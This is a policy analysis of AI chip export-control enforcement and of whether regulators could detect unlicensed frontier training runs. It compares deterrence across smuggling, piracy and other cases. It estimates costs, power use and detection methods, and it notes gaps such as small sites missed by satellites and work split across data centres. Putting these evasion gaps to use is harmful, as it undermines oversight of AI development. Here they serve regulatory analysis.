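A chip that leaves the United States legally can change hands several times. An investigation covered in the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) found that some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence for sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is located. It repeated this in May 2026 guidance, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But each extra sale gives an exporter more reason to say it didn't know where the chips would end up, and a criminal case depends on what the exporter knew.

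Chinese companies could also avoid smuggling by renting chips in another country over the internet. Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its estimate because the rules generally allowed them. A developer who rents needs no broker or false documents and gets the same model. If the smuggling cases deterred developers, some may therefore have switched from buying chips to renting them.

The November 2026 rule is meant to close this gap. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads* (2026) says the rule will hurt Chinese companies that train models in data centres in countries like Malaysia and Thailand. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions".

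Unlike a prison sentence, withholding chips doesn't require arresting or extraditing anyone. A Malaysian data centre owner may never visit the United States, but the business needs new Nvidia chips every few years, and BIS can withhold them. The threat is weaker against an owner who already has enough chips for one long training run and doesn't expect to need more. BIS must also find out who the customers are, and a Chinese developer could spread its work over several data centres that each stay below the limit. The rule adds together "linked" data centres that work as a unit, but not ones that only share a customer.

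### Proposals to track chips

Most proposed reforms try to make diversion easier to notice. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies. Those companies would tag chips at the point of sale, use digital shipping records and report to BIS. This would make diversion harder during the first sale and the journey out of the country, but it would do less to stop a buyer who receives the chips properly and resells them six months later.

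A Senate bill called the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informers a share of the fines. Such rewards seem well suited to large smuggling schemes, which need many people. The Super Micro indictment mentions executives, brokers and a logistics company as well as the three defendants, and any of them could have reported the scheme.

The Chip Security Act would go further by requiring exporters to check where their chips are after delivery. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and has to travel both ways, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a server in Singapore in under 26 milliseconds. A slow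 reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because network congestion can also cause delays.

Location checks would have been useful in the Super Micro case, where the defendants allegedly misled people who inspected the servers in person. Somebody would still have to investigate when a chip stopped responding, since chips also break or go offline for ordinary reasons. The checks couldn't find chips smuggled before the system existed, and they would show where a chip is but not whether anyone is using it for a frontier training run. Foreign customers may also distrust hardware that reports its location to an American-controlled server.

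The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, argues that China has few alternatives to foreign chips. It says Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while annual Chinese demand for the H20 alone was about 1.8 million. If that is right, better tracking would slow Chinese developers down, but less so as Chinese manufacturers caught up.

### Suppliers can go to prison, but their customers rarely will

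All the defendants in the five cases are accused of selling, brokering or shipping chips, and none of training a model with them. A buyer in China is about as safe from American prosecutors as a ransomware leader in Russia, since China doesn't extradite its own citizens, and reselling the chips there is legal. The cases therefore test whether punishment deters suppliers.

Deterrence seems to work best on suppliers with a large legal business. Nvidia and Super Micro reported the suspicious orders for Thailand even though the sale was worth about $170 million. They may have feared prosecution, or needed the government's goodwill for their other exports. But the people who run a company don't always share its interest in obeying the law. Liaw allegedly deceived Super Micro, which he helped found. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing*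 (2026), a think tank's brief on the Super Micro indictment, takes the case as evidence that the government can't leave enforcement to the industry.

Small brokers have much less to lose. The prosecutor in Operation Gatekeeper called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", so only the threat of prison could have deterred its owner. The prison penalty had been law since 2018, but Epoch AI estimates that smuggling still grew from perhaps a few thousand chips in 2023 to about 280,000 in 2025. However, the government had charged almost nobody over AI chips until the second half of 2025. The increase is therefore good evidence that a long maximum sentence achieves little when hardly anyone is caught, but weak evidence about what the recent arrests will do. Epoch AI thinks the arrests may have reduced smuggling, but its estimates stop at the end of 2025.

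The price of smuggled chips could help show whether prosecutions worry brokers. If enforcement works like a tax, as Reuter and Kleiman argued about drugs, brokers who feel more at risk should charge more. Epoch AI reports that one seller handled $50 million worth of hardware that resold for $103 million, and another handled $180 million worth that resold for $230 million. These markups of 106% and 28% cover transport and profit as well as risk, so they don't show how worried the brokers were. A rise in markups after the 2026 arrests, with lawful supply unchanged, would be better evidence that brokers felt more at risk.

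The threat of prosecuting suppliers affects customers mainly through this higher price, which may not change their plans. The developer in the earlier invented example expected a net gain of $1.2 billion from a run that cost $500 million. If the whole $500 million went on chips and smuggling doubled their price, the expected gain would still be $700 million. A shortage would be a bigger obstacle than the price, because a developer who can't get enough chips can't finish the run.

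Lawful supply seems to affect customers more directly. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in about three months, according to Financial Times reporting that Epoch AI cites. When the restriction ended in July, demand on the black market appeared to fall, although the risk of prison had not increased. China then discouraged its own companies from buying the H20, and it isn't clear whether smuggling picked up again.

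## The features that decided the five cases

Drug dealers on the dark web faced far longer sentences than the owners of cryptocurrency exchanges. Yet the exchanges pleaded guilty and paid billions of dollars, while the drug trade recovered within months. Six features of the offences and the offenders explain that difference better than the size of the penalty does, and they also account for much of what happened with booters, ransomware and smuggled chips.

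### Six features and how the cases score

The features describe the people who run an illegal trade, not their customers.

- The act is visible while under way. Someone who could intervene, such as a police force or a supplier, can observe it before it is complete or has paid off.
- Investigators can trace the act to a person. They can connect it to a named individual or company with evidence that would convince a court.
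- That person is within reach. The suspect lives in, or is willing to travel to, a country that will prosecute or extradite.
- Offenders are few and hard to replace. The authorities could pursue all the important ones, and if one disappears, nobody else can fill the gap within a few months.
- Offenders have lawful assets to lose. They own a business, savings, a licence or a career that is legal in itself and that a conviction could destroy.
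- Offenders depend on a chokepoint. They need a supplier or service that they can't easily replace and that the authorities can influence.

In the earlier model of a developer's decision, visibility and a chokepoint raise q, the chance of interdiction. Traceability and reach raise p, the chance of punishment. Police need both, so p stays low if either is missing. Lawful assets raise F, the penalty. The model leaves out the number of offenders because it describes one person's choice. But that number affects whether stopping one person reduces total offending, and how much effort police can give each offender.

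| Feature | Booters | Ransomware | Drug markets | Exchanges | Chip smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible while under way | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Traceable to a person | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Within reach | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Few and hard to replace | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Lawful assets to lose | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
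| Dependent on a chokepoint | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| What followed enforcement | Attacks fell for weeks | LockBit shrank, rivals grew | Sales dipped, then rose | Guilty pleas after years of profit | Unclear; the main arrests are recent |

Several of these scores are debatable:

- Ransomware is partly visible because the break-in is secret but the victim finds out before paying.
- Ransomware gets a "no" for reach, although police caught three of the seven LockBit defendants, because the leaders mostly stay in Russia.
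- Drug markets get a "yes" for reach because police could usually make an arrest once they had a name, and the hard part was getting the name.
- Drug markets do need Tor, the post and cryptocurrency, but the authorities can't cut those off without cutting off everyone else.
- Booters partly depend on a chokepoint because losing HackForums and PayPal hurt them, though a new domain took only an hour to set up.
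- The exchanges are partly within reach because they were based offshore but their founders chose to come to court.
- Exchanges of Binance's size are few, but a customer can switch to another one quickly.
- Liberty Reserve is an exception in its column, since it had little lawful business to protect.
- An illegal chip shipment looks like a lawful one until somebody checks the buyer, as Nvidia and Super Micro did with the orders for Thailand.
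- Chip smuggling involves many small sellers, but one alleged ring accounts for most of the chips behind American charges.

Booters and drug markets both survived even though they advertise openly, and when police arrested drug sellers in many countries, others took their place. Visibility and the ability to arrest offenders are therefore not enough for enforcement to succeed. Chip smuggling still grew through 2025, even though smugglers face the tightest chokepoint of the five cases. A supplier can withhold chips from smugglers only if it knows, or bothers to find out, where the chips are going.

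The exchanges differ most clearly from the other cases in their lawful assets, although their known owners and bank accounts may have mattered as much. The scores shouldn't be added up, because identifying a suspect who is in Russia hardly raises the chance of a prison sentence, while a strong chokepoint can stop an offence even if nobody learns who was responsible.

### Megaupload and BitTorrent as a test

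The scores above don't take into account illegal file-sharing, which came in two very different forms. Megaupload was a company that stored files for its users and paid those whose uploads were downloaded often. American prosecutors said it had earned more than $175 million from subscriptions and advertising while helping people copy films and other works illegally. BitTorrent lets users send pieces of a file directly to one another. Websites such as The Pirate Bay help them find a film but don't store it, so police can't seize the films by seizing the website.

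| Feature | Megaupload | People sharing through BitTorrent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible while under way | Yes | Yes |
| Traceable to a person | Yes | Partly |
| Within reach | Partly | Yes |
| Few and hard to replace | No | No |
| Lawful assets to lose | Yes | Yes |
| Dependent on a chokepoint | Yes | Partly |

BitTorrent users can see each other's internet addresses, which identify a household but not always a person. Most users have wages and savings and live in countries with working courts. They partly depend on a chokepoint because internet providers can block the websites they use to find files. Megaupload couldn't operate without its servers, domain and bank accounts, but its users had about 300 similar hosts to choose from.

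From these scores, one would expect the authorities to close Megaupload easily and frighten similar companies, but not to stop people from copying films. That is roughly what happened. On 19 January 2012 American authorities seized the site. The next day Hong Kong customs froze about $39 million of its assets, and police in New Zealand arrested its founder, Kim Dotcom, and three other executives. By 22 January none of the site's files were available.

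Punishing Dotcom has taken much longer. *One more appeal to go for Dotcom* (Farrar, 2026) reports that New Zealand's Court of Appeal rejected his latest challenge to extradition only in mid-2026, more than 14 years after his arrest, and that a further appeal to the Supreme Court was still possible. The operation worked because it took away the company's servers and money, which didn't require anyone to stand trial.

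It also seems to have deterred some competitors. In *Clickonomics*, Lauinger, Szydlowski and colleagues (2013) tracked links to pirated files across dozens of hosting companies before and after the closure. Three rivals (Filesonic, Wupload and X7) left the file-sharing business, and most of the others changed or ended their payments to uploaders. Nobody had raided these companies, but they had revenue and known websites and could see what might happen to them. This is some of the better evidence that a criminal case against one company can change what others do.

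But new hosts kept opening, slightly faster than before. Many used ready-made software that cost from $200. On one large site that collected links, the typical film, programme or game had 48 alternative downloads in March 2011 and 43 in March 2012. Copyright owners would have had to remove all 43 to make that title unavailable there.

BitTorrent is the harder test, because its users had most of the features that favour deterrence and still carried on. There were too many of them to pursue. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2018) summarises research finding that record companies' lawsuits against people who shared music noticeably reduced the number of pirated songs on offer but left plenty available. An offender can be visible, identifiable and within reach of the courts and still run almost no risk if millions of others are doing the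 same thing.

### What Megaupload's closure did for film revenue

Danaher and Smith (2014), in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, examined whether the closure led people to pay for films. Megaupload disappeared everywhere at once, so no country kept it and could serve as a comparison. They instead compared countries by how popular it had been. In December 2011, nearly 17% of internet users in Spain visited Megaupload or its sister site Megavideo, compared with just under 2% in the United States. If some of these people switched to paying, legal sales should have risen more in Spain.

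After the closure, sales rose more where Megaupload had been popular. For each extra percentage point of internet users who had visited it, weekly digital film sales were about 2.5% to 3.3% higher than they would otherwise have been. Danaher and Smith estimated that three major studios' revenue from digital sales and rentals rose by 6.5% to 8.5% across 12 countries over 18 weeks. They found no similar pattern around the same date a year later, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely.

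The result still depends on only 12 countries, and France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico account for much of the simple correlation in sales. It also leaves out DVDs and cinemas. *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer, 2017) found that widely released films earned more in cinemas after the closure, but that the average effect across all films was negative. One likely reason is that people who had watched a small film illegally used to recommend it to others.

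Even if the estimate is right, few of Megaupload's users became customers. The estimated increase is 54,000 to 66,000 sales and rentals a week. Megaupload and Megavideo had about 24 million visitors a month in the 12 countries, so the three studios gained roughly one transaction a month for every hundred visitors. Some of the others presumably bought films from other studios or watched less, but many must have found another illegal source.

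### Where the users went

Browsing records from a similar case show this more directly. Kino.to was a German streaming site with 79% of the illegal market when the authorities closed it in June 2011. *Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) compared the browsing of 5,000 people in Germany with that of 15,000 people in France, Italy and the UK. German visits to piracy sites fell by only 4.5% overall. Kino.to's users cut their visits to these sites by about 27%, but there was little sign that they paid for more films instead.

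News coverage of the closure also brought in new users. People who had never visited kino.to but clicked on articles about its closure increased their visits to other piracy sites by about 35%. Most of that increase followed articles that named alternative sites or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. Ladegaard suspected the same effect when drug sales rose after Ulbricht's sentence, but he had only market totals. The German study recorded which articles each person read and which sites they visited, so it is considerably stronger evidence that publicity about enforcement can backfire.

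Closing several sites together seems to work better than closing one. Danaher, Smith and Telang studied three rounds of court orders that made British internet providers block piracy sites:

| Sites blocked | Effect on piracy | Effect on legal viewing by affected users |
|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Small reduction | None |
| 19 video sites, 2013 | Clear reduction | Use of paid streaming up 11% |
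| 52 more sites, 2014 | Not given in their summary | Subscriptions up 10%, free legal sites with adverts up 11.5% |

When the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, users went to copies of it or to other sites. When they blocked 19 sites, finding a replacement took more effort, and some people decided to pay. The film industry's trade association gives money to the research group of Danaher and colleagues, who say the association had no control over the work. The blocking result fits the drug markets, where closing AlphaBay and Hansa together reduced the number of markets for longer than earlier operations had. How easily customers can replace an offender therefore depends partly on how many offenders the authorities remove at once.

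The file-sharing case also shows that the six features leave out whether people have a good legal alternative. MUSO, a company that tracks piracy, reports in *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026) that visits to music piracy sites fell by 40% in 2025, while visits to piracy sites for books and comics fell by less than 1%. It attributes the drop in music piracy to cheap legal streaming, and the lack of a similar drop for books and comics to slow official translations of Japanese comics. MUSO counts visits, not downloads, and it didn't test these explanations against others. A legal alternative may also have reduced black-market demand for AI chips, which appeared to fall when the United States allowed sales of the H20 again.

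Piracy overall is still very common. MUSO counted 185.6 billion visits in 2025, down 14% from the year before. *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (Bornas Cayuela, 2026) reports that the average internet user in the EU accessed pirated material 9.2 times a month in 2024, down from 10.2 in 2023.

### Reasons to distrust the comparison

The features outnumber the cases, so many other lists would fit the five outcomes just as well. The features were also chosen after those outcomes and the fate of Megaupload were known. They are useful as questions to ask about a new offence, but not as a formula for predicting how well a ban will work.

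The evidence from each case has its own gaps. Counts of attacks don't show how many people thought about opening a booter and decided against it. Researchers can only estimate what would have happened without enforcement, and the two studies of the December 2018 booter seizures had different results.

Most of the studies are also short. The drops in booter attacks lasted three to 13 weeks, and Danaher and Smith had 18 weeks of sales data after Megaupload closed. They saw no sign that the gain was fading, but it might have faded later. In Sweden, total music sales rose by 36% after a new copyright law, then fell back to their old level within six months, possibly because nobody enforced the law. With only 18 weeks of data, that rise could have looked lasting. Short studies can also miss slow benefits, such as a generation of gamers growing up knowing that booters are illegal.

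The choice of cases probably makes enforcement look worse than it is. Researchers study crimes that persist, because they can count them. Hardly anyone seems to run a nuclear reactor without a licence, for example, so there are no weekly figures on unlicensed reactors and no papers on the effects of a crackdown. Running an unlicensed reactor may have more in common with frontier AI training than running a booter does. But reactors are expensive and fuel is hard to get, so the rarity of the offence doesn't show that the prison sentence deters anybody.

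### When a 30% reduction is not enough

If police cut booter attacks by 30%, they spare thousands of people an attack, even if the other 70% continue. But supporters of a ban on frontier training often want to prevent a catastrophe that a single system could cause, so even one violation could defeat that aim.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. If ten developers could each carry out an unlicensed run, and each independently had a 20% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (1 − 0.2)^10, or about 89%.

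| Chance that each developer goes ahead | Expected number of runs | Chance of at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 89% |
| 14% (30% lower) | 1.4 | 78% |
| 2% (90% lower) | 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.5% (97.5% lower) | 0.05 | 5% |

A law that prevented 30% of the runs would reduce the chance of at least one run by only 11 percentage points. It would have to prevent nearly all of them to bring that chance down to 5%. Real developers also watch each other, so one that went ahead might encourage the rest.

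This is a strong argument against partial enforcement only if a single run is very likely to cause a catastrophe. If each run had a 1% chance of causing one, the total risk would be about 2% without the law and 1.4% with a law that prevented 30% of the runs. The risk would fall nearly in proportion to the number of runs, as it does with booter attacks. Partial enforcement could also be worthwhile if it delayed the first dangerous run by a few years and people used that time to make such systems safer. But anyone who believes the first unlicensed run could be fatal needs a law that stops nearly every attempt, and enforcement came nowhere near that in any of the five cases.

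## Whether an unlicensed training run could be seen in time

To stop nearly every attempt, the authorities would have to notice an unlicensed training run before it ends, because the finished model is a file that is easy to copy. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that the parameters of the top openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

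### Chips, money and power

The Sanders–Casar pause would forbid training runs of 10^25 operations or more. The largest run of early 2026 probably used close to 10^27. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* guessed roughly that figure for Anthropic's Mythos model.

If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum at the usual 16-bit precision, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^27 takes about 700 million. At this more realistic speed, the 1,776 H100s that Hao Global probably got into China would need more than five months, rather than ten weeks, to reach 10^25 operations.

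Nvidia's newer B200 is more than twice as fast. Figures in *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models trained with B200s, imply a maximum of about 2.2 × 10^15 operations a second, 40% of which is roughly 9 × 10^14. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists hourly prices of $2.82 for an H100 and $3.68 for a B200, apparently from spring 2026.

The table assumes a 90-day run and a power draw of 1.3 kilowatts per H100, which matches the 130 megawatts (MW) that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives for 100,000 of them. The 2 kilowatts for a B200 is an estimate from the power and capacity of the largest data centres.

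| | 10^25, H100 | 10^25, B200 | 10^27, H100 | 10^27, B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 7 million | 3.1 million | 700 million | 310 million |
| Rent | $20 million | $11 million | $2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Chips needed for 90 days | 3,200 | 1,400 | 320,000 | 140,000 |
| Power, before cooling | 4 MW | 3 MW | 420 MW | 290 MW |

These costs cover only the final run, not staff, data or earlier experiments. Rents also vary a lot. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports a median advertised price of $5.45 an hour for the newest generation of chips in November 2026, which would raise the two B200 figures to $17 million and $1.7 billion. Owning the data centre would cost a developer far more upfront. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW), or about $11 billion for a site that could finish the larger run in 90 days.

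A developer could use fewer chips and train for longer, but Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months. Even over nine months, the larger run would draw about 95 MW.

### How the threshold decides who could commit the offence

If lawmakers lower the threshold tenfold, the cheapest forbidden run costs a tenth as much. Epoch AI has listed the publicly known models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. The list dates from mid-2025, so its counts are minimums today.

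| Threshold | Rent for the smallest forbidden run (B200) | Public models above it by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | $110,000 | At least 324 |
| 10^25 | $11 million | 33, from 12 developers |
| 10^26 | $110 million | 2 with an estimate that high |
| 10^27 | $1.1 billion | None with an estimate that high |

The 12 developers include the well-known American laboratories, Mistral in France, three Chinese companies and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Several models on the list have no numerical estimate, so more than two may have passed 10^26.

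The number of large models is growing quickly. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (with a range of 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. One developer can release many models, so there are fewer potential offenders than models. But many companies that have never trained a frontier model could afford $11 million, though very few could afford $1.1 billion.

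Advocates of limits on AI training disagree about how strict they should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would forbid training above a set amount of computation, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest limit would outlaw a run that costs about $1 million in rented hardware.

### What outsiders can observe

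The table summarises six possible sources of evidence, using the B200 figures above and assuming that the smaller run has a building to itself.

| Source | Run of 10^25 (3 MW) | Run of 10^27 (290 MW) | Separates forbidden training from lawful use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Probably missed | Building visible | No |
| Electricity supply | One of many similar loads | Load visible | Only with a special meter |
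| Chip sales records | Buyer may be unknown | Buyer usually known | No |
| Cloud providers' records | Visible if the chips are rented | Visible if the chips are rented | Partly |
| Financial accounts | Easy to overlook | Hard to overlook | No |
| Informers | Possible | Likely | Yes, if they know the project |

#### Satellite images

Modern AI data centres give off so much heat that most of their cooling equipment stands outside or on the roof. This equipment, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, distinguishes them from warehouses and factories. Analysts can estimate how much power the chips draw by counting the fans on the cooling units. In the two cases where Epoch AI later learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. It has also made mistakes. For example, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin after its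 researchers mistook one kind of cooler for another.

This method improved quickly. Epoch AI's public database covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power when it began in late 2025 and an estimated 46% by 3 December 2026, although the true share could be from 30% to 79%. It now lists 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing. Most are in the United States, including 15 in Texas.

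Small sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal facilities above about 10 MW, roughly 10,000 H100s. They base this on one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, even though the larger end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

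A training run of 10^27 FLOP is therefore too large for a small building. A run of 10^25 FLOP could fit in a building that goes unnoticed in satellite images, or use a small part of a well-known one.

#### Electricity supply

Utility companies know which customers use a lot of power day and night, which gives investigators a list of sites to check, but the list is long. Estimates from 2023 put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. Cryptocurrency mines draw a similarly steady load, and the US government has identified 137 of them in the United States.

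A faster meter at the site could reveal more. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips that answer users' questions don't share this rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases.

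This is promising, but the data came from a model of a data centre, not a real one. Other machines with a regular cycle also set off the alarm. If officials treated every five-minute reading separately, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about three false alarms a day at a single site, so they would have to combine many readings before sending anyone. The meter also can't show whether a training run is licensed, because the rhythm is the same either way.

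#### Chip sales records

Very few companies make advanced AI chips or the parts for them. One firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines, and three make the memory the chips need. Outsiders can estimate quarterly deliveries. For example, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026.

Tracing chips to their owners is harder. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to an owning company, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. If each matched an H100, those million chips could in principle support about 300 training runs of 10^25 FLOP at once, or three of 10^27. They presumably belong to many owners, most of whom have no interest in training a frontier model. Still, the missing chips matter much more under a low threshold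 than under a high one. Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace because their sellers avoid keeping formal records.

#### Financial accounts and informers

Few organisations could spend $1.1 billion on one project without lenders, investors or auditors noticing, but an $11 million computing bill is unremarkable at a large technology company. Even the larger sum is weak evidence of a training run by itself, since an invoice for a million chip-hours looks the same whether the chips trained a model or served customers.

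People inside the project know what the chips are for, and may know months before the run starts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international officials among the ways to learn of a secret programme. Barnett adds that fairly few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government that recruited many of them into a hidden project would struggle to hide their absence. A small run needs fewer people and so has fewer potential informers. Some tips will also be mistaken or malicious, so officials need a way to check them.

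### Cloud companies as record keepers

Many developers rent their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave in 2026. These providers already hold much of the evidence a regulator would want.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what such providers could report without reading their customers' code or data:

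- Bills put an upper limit on the operations that a customer performed, and customers can hardly falsify them.
- Power use and traffic between machines can usually show whether a large job is training or serving users. Providers collect this already to keep their equipment healthy.
- Names, addresses and payment details identify the customer, though people can fake some of these, so large customers would need stricter checks.

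A provider could also act on what it finds, by refusing to supply more than a certain number of chips until the developer shows a licence, or by cutting off a job that has no approval. Banks do something similar to prevent money laundering when they check identities and question suspicious transfers. In early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies, under the executive order that Trump later revoked. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend such checks to domestic customers training at the frontier.

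A regulator would have to combine reports from several providers to see everything a customer like OpenAI does. The bigger difficulty is that some developers, including Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, train on chips in their own data centres, where there is no outside provider to report them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, but a company that had decided to break the law would then be reporting on itself.

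Tracing a run to a company should be fairly easy once somebody has noticed it. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and large data centres need building permits, power contracts and leases. In this respect, training resembles the cryptocurrency exchanges more than the drug markets, where police often had only a nickname. Prosecutors would still need internal messages or a witness to show which executives approved the run.

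### Why a regulator can see the building and miss the offence

The largest AI data centres are easy to see. The last two columns below show how long each would take to complete a training run using all its chips at once, assuming 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each H100-equivalent.

| Data centre | Owner | Power | H100-equivalents | 10^25 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 5 hours | 20 days |
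| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 7 hours | 28 days |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 8 hours | 35 days |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 9 hours | 38 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 9 hours | 38 days |

The owner of a data centre is often not its user. OpenAI is named as the user of the Abilene site and Anthropic as the user of New Carlisle, but Epoch AI says that the arrangement between owner and user is often secret. There are also many more large data centres than these. CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300 With AWS, Google, Microsoft Owning Over Half* counts about 1,300 belonging to the biggest cloud and internet companies, and most of their work has nothing to do with training AI.

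The authorities would have plenty of warning that a company was capable of an illegal training run, but very little warning of the run itself. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and satellite images show much of that construction. Once operating, such a site could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in less than a day. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, China, which has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, could finish one in three days.

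A training run of 10^25 operations would not look unusual either. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Fairwater Atlanta could perform 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a run of 10^25 would have used roughly 2% of the site's monthly capacity.

Large developers also train models all the time for lawful reasons. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an analyst who says they spend a lot of their computing power on experiments to find out which methods work. An inspector who learned that a building was being used for training would therefore have almost no evidence of an offence. The offence is putting too many operations into one model without a licence, so proving it requires adding up the operations and connecting them to a particular model.

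### What inspection and reporting would add

Developers could declare each large run before it begins, with its planned size, place and dates. Inspectors would then compare the declarations with the provider's bills, the power meter and the chips' own activity records. They could also repeat a small sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result, a method Koopmanschap and Barten list among existing proposals. Barnett suggests stationing inspectors permanently on site, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

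Suppose a data centre full of B200s sold or used 100 million chip-hours in a quarter, and its operator can explain 95 million of them. The remaining 5 million hours would be enough for about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. Inspectors would know the largest run those hours could conceal and could ask for an explanation, though they wouldn't know whether anyone had broken the law.

How well compute records can reveal an unlicensed run depends on the licensing threshold. Colossus 2 could perform almost 2 × 10^28 useful operations in a year. If its records were wrong by 1%, the error could hide nearly 19 runs of 10^25 operations, but less than a fifth of a run of 10^27. A regulator could probably police the higher threshold with ordinary bookkeeping, but it would need continuous access to the machines to police the lower one.

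A duty to report would also make prosecution easier, because prosecutors could charge a company with running an undeclared large cluster or filing a false report without having to prove what the chips produced. Licensed money businesses already face rules of this kind. But declarations only help with data centres that the regulator can enter. For undeclared buildings, or those in another country, the authorities would still have to rely on images, sales records and informers.

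Monitoring could also lead to a faster response than the courts have managed, because a provider can stop a suspicious job the same day. Reporting would therefore raise the chances of both stopping an unlicensed run and punishing those responsible.

### How the window narrows

All of this assumes that dangerous models need enormous training runs. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. He argues that governments could lose the ability to impose such a halt, and groups the possible causes into four kinds: losing track of the chips, thresholds that stop working, the creation of a dangerous model, and political resistance.

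Better algorithms are the most predictable reason that thresholds become less effective. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies both rates to a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today, assuming the same chips and a 90-day run.

| | Operations at 3× a year | Power | Operations at 60× a year | Power |
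|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^27 | 290 MW | 10^27 | 290 MW |
| After 1 year | 3 × 10^26 | 97 MW | 2 × 10^25 | 5 MW |
| After 2 years | 10^26 | 32 MW | 3 × 10^23 | 0.08 MW |
| After 3 years | 4 × 10^25 | 11 MW | 5 × 10^21 | About 1 kilowatt |

The run would stay visible to satellites for about three years at the slower rate, but for less than ten months at the faster one. At the faster rate, it would need only one chip after three years. That last figure is hard to believe, and a rate measured over a short period may not continue. But the range shows that no one can promise much about how long a threshold will last.

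Lawmakers can lower the limit to keep up with progress, or start with a low one. The Sanders–Casar bill sets it at 10^25, a hundredth of what the largest runs probably use, which leaves room for several years of progress at the slower rate. But the ban then covers far more developers, and runs too small for outsiders to see. A limit of 10^27 would be much easier to enforce today but might be worthless in two years.

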